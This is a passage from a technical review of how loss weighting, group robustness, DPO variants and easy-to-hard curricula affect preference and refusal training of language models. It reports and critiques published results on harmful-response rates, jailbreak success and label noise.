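Focal loss more than triples the ten severe failures' share of the signal, but it raises their combined weight only from 9.5 to 11.3. Their share rises mainly because the two easy rows drop from 58% of the signal to 2%, and those rows contain the refusals that training is supposed to preserve. FocalPO barely changes the division. Self-paced learning leaves out high-loss examples, so it protects the model from the wrong labels but also ignores the severe failures.

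The 40 mislabeled examples get four times the share of the 10 severe ones in every column that includes them. No choice of γ, threshold or quota can change that, because a rule based on p gives examples with the same p the same weight. Boosting has the same limitation. If the first classifier gets only those 50 examples wrong, AdaBoost multiplies their weights by 199, which gives the mislabeled examples 40% of the total weight and the severe ones 10%.

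Group DRO can distinguish the severe examples from the mislabeled ones because the groups contain information that the loss doesn't. If the severe ten form their own group, its average loss is 3.0 and that of everything else is 0.04, so nearly all the weight soon goes to the ten. If a developer instead groups all the "hard examples" together, the mislabeled ones again outweigh the severe ten four to one. A severity weight also works, since multiplying the loss of the ten by 20 under cross-entropy raises their share to 40% and cuts the mislabeled share to 8%. A severe example with a wrong label would then do twenty times the damage, so developers should check those labels before raising the weight.

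### Telling a wrong label from a real failure

Weinshall and Amir (2018), in *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, explain why an example's current loss is not enough to decide its weight. They distinguish this loss from the example's loss under the best model that training could reach. For two simple kinds of model, they prove that training approaches the best model faster on examples with a low loss under it. Among examples with the same loss under the best model, training is faster on those with a higher current loss. When the loss under the best model is not held fixed, a higher current loss can sometimes slow training.

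This explains much of the apparent conflict between the two emphases. The most useful examples are those that the current model fails and a better model would get right. The severe ten fit this description, but the mislabeled forty do not, because a better model's answers would still not match their labels. The proofs cover linear regression and a simple classifier, which are very different from a language model, but the distinction does not depend on the proofs.

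Nobody has the best model, so developers need a substitute. Weinshall and Amir suggest a stronger model or the result of an earlier round of training. Suppose a stronger model gives the training label a probability of 0.9 on the severe ten and 0.05 on the mislabeled forty. Subtracting its loss from the current model's loss leaves 2.9 for each severe example and zero for each mislabeled one. Held-out loss is a worse substitute here because it is high for rare examples as well as for wrong labels.

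Only fifty examples have p = 0.05, so a person can also read them all. Correcting the forty labels would raise the ten severe examples' share under focal loss from 10.9% to 19.3%, a bigger gain than they got from switching from cross-entropy to focal loss. Strongly emphasizing failed cases makes much more sense after someone has checked the labels.

### When weights stop mattering

A large network may be able to fit every training example without trading one off against another. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested how this affects importance weighting. This method multiplies each example's loss by how common that kind of example should be, relative to how common it is in the training data. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs. Early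 in training, the weights strongly affected how often the model answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, most weightings gave results indistinguishable from no weighting.

Differently weighted models agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for models that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 82% uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, the weights made surprisingly little difference. Flipping 5% of the labels did not restore their effect, since the network could fit the wrong labels too.

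A little algebra shows why the effect fades. For an example that the model gets right with confidence, the weight on the logit, 1 − p, is close to e^(−z). Multiplying it by w gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 256 is therefore equivalent to lowering z by ln 256, or about 5.5. Unless something stops it, training keeps increasing z on examples the model already fits, so a fixed shift of 5.5 matters less and less.

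Anything that stops z from growing can preserve the effect of the weights. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of this effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training but does not penalize large parameters, did not. Batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network, also restored some of the effect, but they could not explain why. Removing examples from one class clearly changed the model's predictions, and weighting the loss to compensate did not reverse the change. The theory behind their experiments implies that duplicates lose their effect just as weights do, because they add no new examples. A developer who wants a lasting change in emphasis should therefore write new examples instead of repeating old ones.

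Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved a narrower conclusion in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. For a linear model that can separate its training data perfectly, the weights don't change the solution's final direction, but they do change how fast training reaches it. The bound on the distance from that direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, so a real training run may end long before the weights stop mattering. Larger weights on examples near the decision boundary sped up training, which favors emphasizing hard examples if their labels are right.

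When no setting of the model can fit all the data, the weights permanently affect the solution. This happens in safety data if two annotators give the same prompt opposite labels. The weights then determine which annotator the model follows. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) repeats both the original finding and this explanation.

Most safety training probably stops early enough for the weights to affect the model. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases, and under the more extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, and Liu and colleagues made only one in their preference training. The weights are more likely to lose their effect when a team repeats a small set of refusals many times, until the model fits all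 of them.

### Group robustness needed regularization

The same problem affected the first results for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets in which an easy shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, a set of altered photographs, waterbirds usually appear against water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the task is to recognize blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 images show blond men. MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table gives test accuracy, with ordinary training before the slash and group DRO after it.

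| Setting | Dataset | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 97.3% / 97.4% | 60.0% / 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 94.8% / 94.7% | 41.1% / 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 82.5% / 82.0% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% / 96.6% | 21.3% / 84.6% |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8% / 93.5% | 37.8% / 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% / 93.2% | 6.7% / 86.0% |
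| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% / 91.8% | 25.0% / 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% / 81.4% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Under standard settings, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA and almost not at all on MultiNLI. The models had fitted nearly all the training data, including the worst group, so there was little loss left for the rule to redistribute, yet they failed on new examples from that group. Sagawa and colleagues then prevented a perfect fit, either by making the L2 penalty at least a thousand times stronger or by stopping early. With these changes, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by large margins and lowered average accuracy by up to about three points. On MultiNLI, the only language task, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

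Without group DRO, regularization lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. With ordinary training on CelebA, the strong penalty raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.8% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 37.8%. A developer who looked only at the average would have seen an improvement. When a model trained this way cannot fit everything, its accuracy drops first on the smallest group, because errors there lower the average least.

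Fixed weights were less reliable than group DRO. In a separate comparison with more tuning, Sagawa and colleagues sampled every group equally often. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.8% to 83.3%, close to group DRO's 88.9%. On MultiNLI it lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 64.8%, apparently by overemphasizing the rare group at the expense of the others, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a small example in which no fixed weights lead to the solution with the best worst-case performance.

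These results are from 2019 and concern classifiers much smaller than current language models. Some later methods don't need group labels. One from 2021, JTT ("just train twice"), trains a model once, collects the examples it gets wrong, and multiplies their loss by a constant in a second run. Zhou and Wu class it as hard-first. Without group labels, JTT loses the information that separated severe failures from wrong labels. Of the 10,000 examples above, it would collect the fifty at p = 0.05, forty of which are mislabeled.

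Very small groups remain a problem even with good group labels. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, accuracy under group DRO was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Their smallest group had 56 examples. A model could easily memorize the answers to ten examples without learning anything that carries over to the next severe request, so a developer would do better to write more such examples before adjusting their weight.

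## Preference training that drops, down-weights or postpones the pairs a model ranks wrongly

DPO seldom corrects the pairs a model ranks in the wrong order, even though it gives each pair a weight of 1 − p and so should push hardest on those. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the HH-RLHF preference data. When the loss on held-out pairs reached its lowest point, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it had ranked wrongly at the start. The loss had fallen mostly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly. They reproduced their main results with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

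If training on wrongly ranked pairs achieves so little, a developer might do better to give them less weight, leave them out, or train on them later. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on general chat data, and each has beaten ordinary DPO in at least one set of experiments. A method that selects hard pairs has also beaten ordinary DPO.

### What counts as a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues call a pair wrongly ranked if the model gives the worse response a higher probability than the better one. The ranking probability p measures something else, namely how far training has moved the model toward the better response since it started. Rearranging the DPO formula shows how the two are related:

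$$p = \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi(y_l|x)} + c\right]\right) \quad\text{with}\quad c = \log\frac{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}$$

The constant c is the starting model's error on the pair, and it is positive if that model favors the worse response. When training begins, the model is identical to its reference, so the first term in the brackets equals −c and cancels the constant. Every pair therefore starts at p = 0.5 with a weight of 0.5, so DPO's first update does not favor the pairs the model ranks wrongly.

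The model corrects a ranking when the first term reaches zero, which happens at p = σ(βc). Chen and colleagues prove the equivalent statement for the loss, which has to fall to −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, a common setting, p has to reach 0.73 if c is 10 and 0.993 if c is 50. When c is 50, the pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.007 by that point, so DPO has almost stopped training on the pair before its ranking changes.

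A c of 50 is not unusual, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Fifty extra tokens with a typical probability of 37% each are enough to produce it. Length therefore explains some of the low scores in the paper. Four widely used chat models, all trained on preferences, gave the better response a higher probability in only 40–42% of pairs from one dataset. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the figures were 53–54%, still close to guessing.

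Perfect training would not correct every pair either. Suppose a share α of people prefer the better response and the training data reflect that split. Chen and colleagues show that the best possible model under either DPO or RLHF then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi^*(y_l|x)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, this corrects starting errors up to c = 22 when agreement is 90%, but only up to about c = 4 when agreement is 60%. The limit comes from the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and it does not hold training back on most pairs. For the same four chat models, the median estimate of accuracy under perfect training was 93–99%.

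It is less clear that a developer should force these corrections. Chen and colleagues tracked a model's ranking accuracy and its win rate, the share of its responses that a judge preferred to a baseline's. Both rose early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. They suspect that pushing the two fixed responses in a pair too far apart damages the model's ability to write, and they don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

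Clean safety data may also be much easier to rank than general chat data. Kumar and colleagues applied the same definition of a correct ranking to judge-filtered preference pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response. After standard DPO, their three models ranked 84–89% of held-out pairs correctly. They did not report accuracy before DPO, so this does not show that DPO corrected many errors. It suggests, however, that accuracies on Chen and colleagues' data are very low partly because the paired responses differ only slightly in quality.

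### Giving wrongly ranked pairs less weight

Liu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings as a reason for FocalPO. FocalPO multiplies the DPO loss by p^γ, which reduces the weight of pairs with a low p. However, the two papers define a wrong ranking differently. With β = 0.1 and c = 50, a pair at p = 0.9 is still ranked wrongly by Chen and colleagues' definition, but FocalPO treats it as correct. FocalPO cannot single out the pairs that Chen and colleagues found hard to correct, because its weight depends on c only through p.

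Liu and colleagues tested FocalPO on two models. They trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from several language models, rated by GPT-4. They trained Llama-3-Instruct 8B on pairs of its own responses, ranked by a reward model. They fixed γ at 0.05 for both models and tried four learning rates per method for Llama.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. Llama's length-corrected win rate rose from 48.2% with DPO to 54.7% with FocalPO. Its uncorrected win rate rose only from 47.5% to 49.8%, which means that much of the larger gain depends on the length correction. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, Llama's score rose from 33.1 to 34.6. Mistral improved by 0.7 to 1.9 points on the three measures.

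SimPO, another variant of DPO, came within about a point of FocalPO on two of the three measures for Llama and beat it on one of the three for Mistral. Liu and colleagues report one score per setting and don't estimate how much it would vary between training runs. At p = 0.5, where every pair starts, FocalPO's weight is only 7% below DPO's, and the difference is even smaller for pairs with a higher p. A gain of 6.5 points from such a small change is surprising, and it would be good to see it repeated over several runs.

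Liu and colleagues also compared the two emphases. One version of the loss used p^0.05 to favor pairs the model ranks correctly, and the other used (1 − p)^1 to favor pairs it ranks wrongly. The first did better than DPO and the second did worse. The researchers concluded that training should prioritize the pairs a model already ranks correctly.

The problem is that the exponents differ by a factor of 20. The table gives the resulting weights on the logit. Its last column gives the weights when the exponents match, a comparison that Liu and colleagues did not run.

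| p | DPO | Favoring right pairs, exponent 0.05 | Favoring wrong pairs, exponent 1 | Favoring wrong pairs, exponent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.019 | 0.093 |

The version that favored wrong pairs raised their weight only slightly, by 13% at p = 0.1, but cut the weight of right pairs by about 80% at p = 0.9. It therefore mainly tested what happens when training neglects the pairs a model gets right, and chat quality suffered. The version that favored right pairs left their weight almost unchanged and cut the weight of wrong pairs by about a fifth. Both versions used the same learning rate, which may have suited one better than the other. A fair comparison would match the exponents and tune the learning rate for each version separately.

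The experiment is decent evidence that training should keep the pairs a model already ranks correctly. It provides little evidence on whether modest extra emphasis on the pairs the model ranks wrongly would help or hurt.

### Dropping the hardest half

Gao and colleagues made a much larger change with Selective DPO, which ranks every pair by its held-out loss. Computing these losses requires six preliminary models. The method then discards the hardest half of the pairs and trains a fresh copy of the model on the rest, from easy to hard.

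On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues' method raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 15.1% with DPO to 27.1% for Mistral 7B, and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Without the length correction, the gains were 16.4 and 9.8 points. They acknowledge that their method favors longer responses, but the corrected gains are still large. Both models also improved by more than six points on Arena-Hard.

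Nearly all of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since Gao and colleagues got about the same results when they shuffled the easy pairs instead of sorting them. This held for four models and two datasets. Including hard pairs lowered quality more on UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than on a smaller dataset with cleaner labels.

They considered several reasons why the hard pairs might do damage, the most obvious being wrong labels. Flipping the labels on the hardest 40% did not help, but that test was too crude to rule out wrong labels. When a reward model chose which labels to flip, the corrected win rate rose by only 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama. This is better evidence that wrong labels are not the main cause, though the reward model may mislabel the same hard pairs.

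Another possibility was that the model forgets the easy pairs once training moves on to the hard ones. Gao and colleagues mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch to prevent this, but saw no improvement. Changing the learning rate did not help either.

They settled on limited capacity as the explanation because the best share of the data to train on rose with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. Each figure is the peak of a curve fitted to chat-quality scores from ten runs. The ranking also has to suit the model. The 7-billion-parameter model improved less when they trained it in an order based on the 3-billion-parameter model's difficulties than in one based on its own.

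If this trend continues, dropping hard pairs should matter less for current frontier models, which are far larger than any of these. But three sizes from one model family are not much to extrapolate from, and frontier developers also train on harder data.

Selective DPO led to lower math accuracy than DPO, a drop that its chat scores did not show. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, Mistral's accuracy was 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues give two reasons: many of the discarded pairs involved math, and the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the automatic scoring did not accept. When they kept the easiest 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, accuracy rose to 28.6%. With Selective DPO, the other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower than with DPO.

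For Mistral, the same change nearly doubled the main chat score and halved the math score. The pairs that taught or preserved math skill were concentrated in the data that the filter removed. The filter could easily remove pairs about rare, severe requests too. Held-out loss is high for any kind of pair with few similar examples in the other half of the data, so a filter that removes the hardest half would probably remove many of these rare pairs. Because there are so few, a developer could easily check their labels by hand and then exempt them from the filter.

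### Keeping only the hard pairs

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends nearly the reverse of Selective DPO. The method uses a model that has already gone through preference training to compute each pair's implicit reward gap, which is the quantity inside σ in the DPO formula. It then trains a different model on only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gap.

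The researchers applied this to four preference datasets, training Tulu 3 8B, an open model, with DPO. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% | 10% chosen by Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
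| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

Training on the smallest-gap pairs beat training on a random tenth of the pairs by 0.9 to 1.3 points on all four datasets, but it clearly beat training on the full dataset on only two. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so more than half of the apparent gain came from using fewer pairs, whatever their difficulty.

Calling these pairs boundary cases is also a little misleading, because the method ranks pairs by signed gap, so a pair with a gap of −5 comes before a pair with a gap of zero. It therefore selects the pairs that the scoring model ranks most wrongly first. If that model misranks more than 10% of a dataset, every selected pair is one it gets wrong, and many may be mislabeled. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that gaps are never negative.

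One result fits this worry. The researchers also trained reward models on the selected pairs, trying several cutoffs on SHP. The model trained on the hardest 10% identified the better response in 80.6% of the safety pairs in a standard benchmark, compared with 61.8% for the model trained on the hardest 5%. Wrong labels among the hardest pairs could explain the drop, but so could the smaller amount of data. The paper doesn't include a model trained on a random 5%, which would have distinguished the two explanations.

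Both papers can be right about their own experiments, since they define a hard pair differently and keep different amounts of data. Selective DPO judges difficulty by whether copies of the model in training, after seeing half the data, rank the pair correctly. Reward-gap selection uses a separate, fully trained model, and a pair that is hard for one model may not be hard for the other. Gao and colleagues also found that keeping too few of the easiest pairs hurts, because the model learns almost nothing from the very easiest ones. In one such pair, the better response answers a simple question and the worse one is full of giggling and bouncing. The table above shows results for the easiest 10%, while Selective DPO uses the easiest 50%. The reward-gap paper's description of Selective DPO also mentions a measure of reward-model uncertainty that Gao and colleagues do not use, so the comparison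 may not be with their exact method.

The most likely way to reconcile the results is that the most useful pairs lie between the extremes. The easiest pairs carry little information, and the hardest are often mislabeled or too difficult for the model to learn. Keeping the easier half removes the damaging pairs and retains the useful middle. Keeping the hardest tenth, as measured with another model, removes the uninformative pairs and may retain enough of the middle to do well. Researchers could test this in a single experiment by training the same model on the same number of pairs from each tenth of the difficulty range, under both definitions of difficulty. Neither paper reports such an experiment.

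Reward models trained on the smallest-gap pairs were more accurate on safety pairs than those trained on the full dataset in all four cases, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. They were less accurate on reasoning pairs in all four. On Skywork, reasoning accuracy fell from 83.5% to 61.4%, while the overall score fell only from 78.1% to 75.9%.

Math performance fell when Gao and colleagues discarded hard pairs, and reasoning performance fell when this method discarded easy ones. Discarding a large share of the data of either kind can remove most of the examples of a particular skill. The safety gain here is evidence for keeping hard pairs, but it is a gain in how well a reward model compares two given responses on average. No one used these reward models to train a language model and then counted its harmful responses.

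### Training on easy pairs first

A developer who does not want to discard hard pairs can postpone them. A 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularized curriculum learning, or training on easy examples before hard ones, in machine learning. Some later researchers found that easy-first training helped, while others found that hard-first training was as good or better.

*When Do Curricula Work?* is the most systematic attempt to answer the question, with more than 25,000 trained image classifiers. The researchers compared ordinary training with three alternatives that start on a small part of the data and gradually add the rest, either from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. The random version is a control that separates the effect of a growing dataset from the effect of the order. The researchers tried 180 schedules for adding the data, with three runs of each.

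With ordinary training time and clean labels, none of the alternatives gave a statistically significant improvement, and random order did at least as well as easy-first or hard-first order. Easy-first training beat ordinary training when the researchers cut the number of passes through the data from the standard 100 to five or one, and when the data contained wrong labels. Hard-first training did not help in either situation.

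Preference training usually has both features, since Liu and colleagues and Gao and colleagues made one pass through their data, and preference labels are often wrong. The results on easy-first ordering come from image classifiers with 10 to 101 classes, but they give some reason to expect that it would also help in safety training.

### Staged-Competence

Kumar and colleagues tested that directly. They started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which other developers had stripped the built-in refusals, so that nearly all safe behavior had to come from the new training. Their method, Staged-Competence, works as follows:

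1. Score every pair by how much closer the untrained model's own response is to the safe response than to the harmful one. Sort the pairs from easy to hard and split them into three equal buckets.
2. Train with DPO on the easiest bucket, using the starting model as the reference. At each step, draw the batch only from the easiest part of the bucket. That part grows from 1% of the bucket to all of it.
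3. At the end of the stage, make the current model the new reference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the middle bucket, then train on the hardest.

The eligible share of the bucket at step t of T is

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

with c₀ = 0.01. (This c has nothing to do with the starting error above.) Half the bucket is eligible a quarter of the way through the stage and 71% of it is eligible at the halfway point, so the schedule adds harder pairs more and more slowly. It comes from earlier work on machine translation.

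The changes of reference model come from Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik and colleagues published in 2024 for general helpfulness. In its original form, a judge ranks four responses to each prompt. The best and worst responses form an easy pair, the best and third-best a medium pair, and the best and second-best a hard pair. Training covers the easy pairs first, then the medium, then the hard, in random order within each stage. The labels only compare pairs from the same prompt, so an "easy" pair for one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair for another. Kumar and colleagues replaced these labels with a single ranking of the whole dataset.

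Changing the reference at the start of each stage makes it identical to the model again, so p returns to 0.5 for every pair and DPO gives them all the same weight. Without the change, earlier training would already have raised p for many of the new pairs, and DPO would give them less weight. The penalty for drifting also restarts from zero, so the model can move further from where it began. Kumar and colleagues found that the average gap in log-probability between safe and harmful responses ended up about 2.5 times as large as with standard DPO, and that it jumped when the reference changed.

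They tested each trained model on three sets of harmful requests that differ from the training prompts. The table gives the share of harmful responses, averaged over the three test sets, three models and three training runs.

| Method | Reference changes | Order of pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | No | Random | 23.5% |
| Sequential | No | Easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | Yes | Easy to hard by stage, random within a stage | 19.1% |
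| Sqrt-Competence | No | Growing pool, easiest first | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | Growing pool within each stage | 9.9% |

The improvement was largest for Qwen3-8B, whose rate fell by 24.8 points, compared with about 8 points for each of the others. The average success rate of five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Over-refusal stayed close to zero. The main drawback was that scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

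The five methods' accuracy in ranking held-out pairs differed by no more than roughly three points. A developer judging them by ranking accuracy would have seen almost no difference between a model that gave harmful responses 23.5% of the time and one that did so 9.9% of the time.

### Thinly covered harms

In the harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, the share of harmful responses fell from 29.7% with standard DPO to 7.5% with Staged-Competence. In the better-covered categories, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Kumar and colleagues emphasize that the drop in the rarer categories, 22.2 points, is nearly twice the drop in the better-covered ones.

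The method removed almost the same proportion of failures in both groups, though, at 75% and 73%, and the thinly covered categories had more failures to remove. That is still a good result for rare prompts, because a method could easily have improved only the common categories. But it doesn't show that easy-first training has a special advantage where data are scarce.

The gains also varied a lot within the thinly covered group. Harmful responses fell from 24.2% to 3.8% for requests about malware and cyberattacks, but only from 42.3% to 18.7% for requests for professional advice that a model is not qualified to give. The largest remaining problem was in a well-covered category, "not clearly harmful", where the rate was still 32.1%. This would be consistent with an unclear policy for that category, which no order of training can fix.

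### Which part of the method helps

None of the five methods trains on hard pairs first. According to the paper's appendix, all four alternatives to standard DPO go from easy pairs to hard ones. The paper also has no version that grows the training pool in random order or changes the reference model between randomly chosen buckets.

These omissions matter because the order is only one of several things that changed. If a hard-first version with the same stages and changes of reference had also reached about 10%, starting with easy pairs would not explain any of the improvement, whereas if it had stayed near 23.5%, the easy start would be essential. *When Do Curricula Work?* found that random order did as well as easy-first training under standard conditions, so the first outcome is a real possibility and worth a few extra runs to test.

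The growing pool also changes how often training uses each pair. Let d be a pair's position in its bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool when c(t) reaches d, which is about d² of the way through the stage. If each batch is a uniform draw from the pool, as the published algorithm implies, the number of times training uses the pair, relative to the average, is

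$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{du}{\sqrt{u}} = 2(1-d)$$

where u is the fraction of the stage completed. The easiest pairs get twice the average and the hardest get almost nothing. Over a stage as long as five passes through the bucket, training would use a pair from the easiest tenth about 9.5 times and a pair from the hardest tenth about 0.5 times. Many pairs in the hardest tenth would never come up.

So a method that seems only to postpone hard pairs also drops some of them and gives the others less weight. Sqrt-Competence applies the same schedule to the whole dataset and barely uses the hardest tenth. The Sequential method also goes from easy to hard but does not favor easy pairs in this way. Sqrt-Competence did much better than Sequential with Qwen3-8B, somewhat better with Yi-1.5-9B and slightly worse with Llama-3-8B. Its gains over Sequential may come from removing the hardest pairs, as Selective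 DPO's do, but the evidence is mixed.

In Staged-Competence, the neglected pairs are spread over all three buckets, so the model trains on most of the hard pairs. But a pair with a severe request that fell at the end of a bucket would still get very little training. A simple precaution would be to put such pairs in the pool from the first step of the stage.

Kumar and colleagues ran two further comparisons that help show how far the results generalize, with one training run per setting. The first used a dataset about four times as large, which they suspect has noisier labels. Staged-Competence cut harmful responses from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen3-8B, but only from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama-3-8B. Standard DPO on the smaller dataset had brought Llama-3-8B down to 22.2%, so for that model the choice of data mattered far more than the order of training.

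The second comparison used the original models with their built-in refusals, which left little to improve. On the hardest of the three test sets, harmful responses fell from 6.7% to 3.8% for Llama-3-8B, from 5.3% to 4.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 5.1% to 3.3% for Yi-1.5-9B. This comparison is closer to what most developers would do, which is add safety training to a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

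### What the benchmarks could detect

Liu et al. and Gao et al. measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge picks the better of two answers to a general instruction. Both papers also report tests of knowledge, reasoning and math, but neither reports how often a model gives a harmful response. Liu et al. state that their method needs more safety data and a fuller evaluation of safety.

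These benchmarks would miss a serious decline in safety. One answer out of 805 can change the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by at most 0.12 points, and the 805 prompts are unlikely to include a request for nerve-agent instructions. If FocalPO or Selective DPO had raised the failure rate on such requests from 0.1% to 1%, every score in the two papers could have been the same. An average can also hide a loss in a skill the benchmarks do cover. For Llama-3-Instruct, accuracy on the math benchmark GSM8K fell from 75.4% with DPO to 72.6% with FocalPO, while the average over six tests rose from 69.6% to 69.9%.

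At γ = 0.05, FocalPO changes the pairs' weights so little that it should have little effect on rare harms. Selective DPO could make them much more common if the severe pairs are among those it discards, or much less common if the discarded pairs are mislabeled ones that teach the model to comply. Running Selective DPO on safety data and counting harmful responses by type of harm would show which happens, but nobody has published that test.

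Kumar and colleagues counted harmful responses, so their results are the most relevant to safety. Their tests could find rare prompts on which a model often fails, and the thinly covered categories are a reasonable stand-in for such prompts. The tests could not reliably find harmful responses that a model rarely gives to a prompt, because the researchers ran each trained model only once on each test set. With three training runs, each method produced three responses per prompt, which gives about a 0.3% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 responses.

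## Refusal training on the prompts a model fails

Refusal training needs only a prompt and a safe response, so a developer can train on the prompts a model gets wrong. The self-mined hardness experiment by Gupta and colleagues tests this most directly, by comparing training on the hardest prompts with training on a random selection from the same pool. "Self-mined" means that the model being trained supplies both the difficulty scores and the safe responses.

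### From 5,000 prompts to a training set

Of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, the pool for Llama-3-8B-Instruct consisted of the 2,388 that drew a harmful response in some but not all of 64 tries. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct never failed on 2,504 of the same 5,000 prompts, sometimes failed on 2,488 and always failed on 8. For each prompt in a model's pool, Gupta and colleagues randomly picked one of that model's safe responses for it to imitate.

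The 8B model failed every time on 5 of the 5,000 prompts, so those prompts had no safe response to imitate and dropped out of the training data. Losing them hardly changes an average, but jailbreaks that work every time are the most useful kind for an attacker and, if the harm is severe, the most important for a developer to include. A person could write the five missing responses in a few minutes.

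Judge errors can put harmful responses into the training data as targets. If the judges miss 2% of harmful responses at random, a prompt the model always fails would have a 73% chance of getting at least one harmful response labeled safe, and would then enter the training pool with a harmful target. If the model fails a prompt 90% of the time, about 15% of the responses labeled safe would be harmful. A majority vote among the judges probably keeps the real miss rate lower, but a person should still read the targets for the hardest prompts.

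Gupta and colleagues then sorted the pool by failure rate and reported results after training on the half with the higher rates. The cutoff was about 6 failures in 64 for the 8B model and 8 in 64 for the 3B model. They treated the other half as having almost no signal. Of the 8B model's 1,194 prompts, 741 had a failure rate under 5%. The paper reports this share as 76%, but its distribution implies 62%. Their reasoning for dropping the low-failure prompts is sound for imitation, since a model that already refuses 98% of the time learns little from one more refusal.

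A prompt that gives a weak training signal can still lead to serious harm. The nerve-agent request would probably show no failures in 64 samples, so it would never enter the pool. If it failed once, it would rank at the bottom and fall into the unused half. Training on the hard prompts might still make the model refuse it more reliably, but this experiment could not detect that because the tests used one response per prompt and always took the most likely next token. That method would miss a one-in-1,000 failure both before and after training.

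### What training on the hardest half did

The researchers compared the hardest half of the pool with a random half and with a control set of ordinary harmless prompts. They also made mixed versions that alternated harmful prompts with look-alikes, which are harmless requests with the role-play or hypothetical framing of a jailbreak. The table gives attack success on the WildJailbreak test set, followed by refusals of look-alikes and of ordinary harmless prompts.

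| Training set | 8B: attack success | 8B: look-alikes refused | 8B: ordinary refused | 3B: attack success | 3B: look-alikes refused | 3B: ordinary refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
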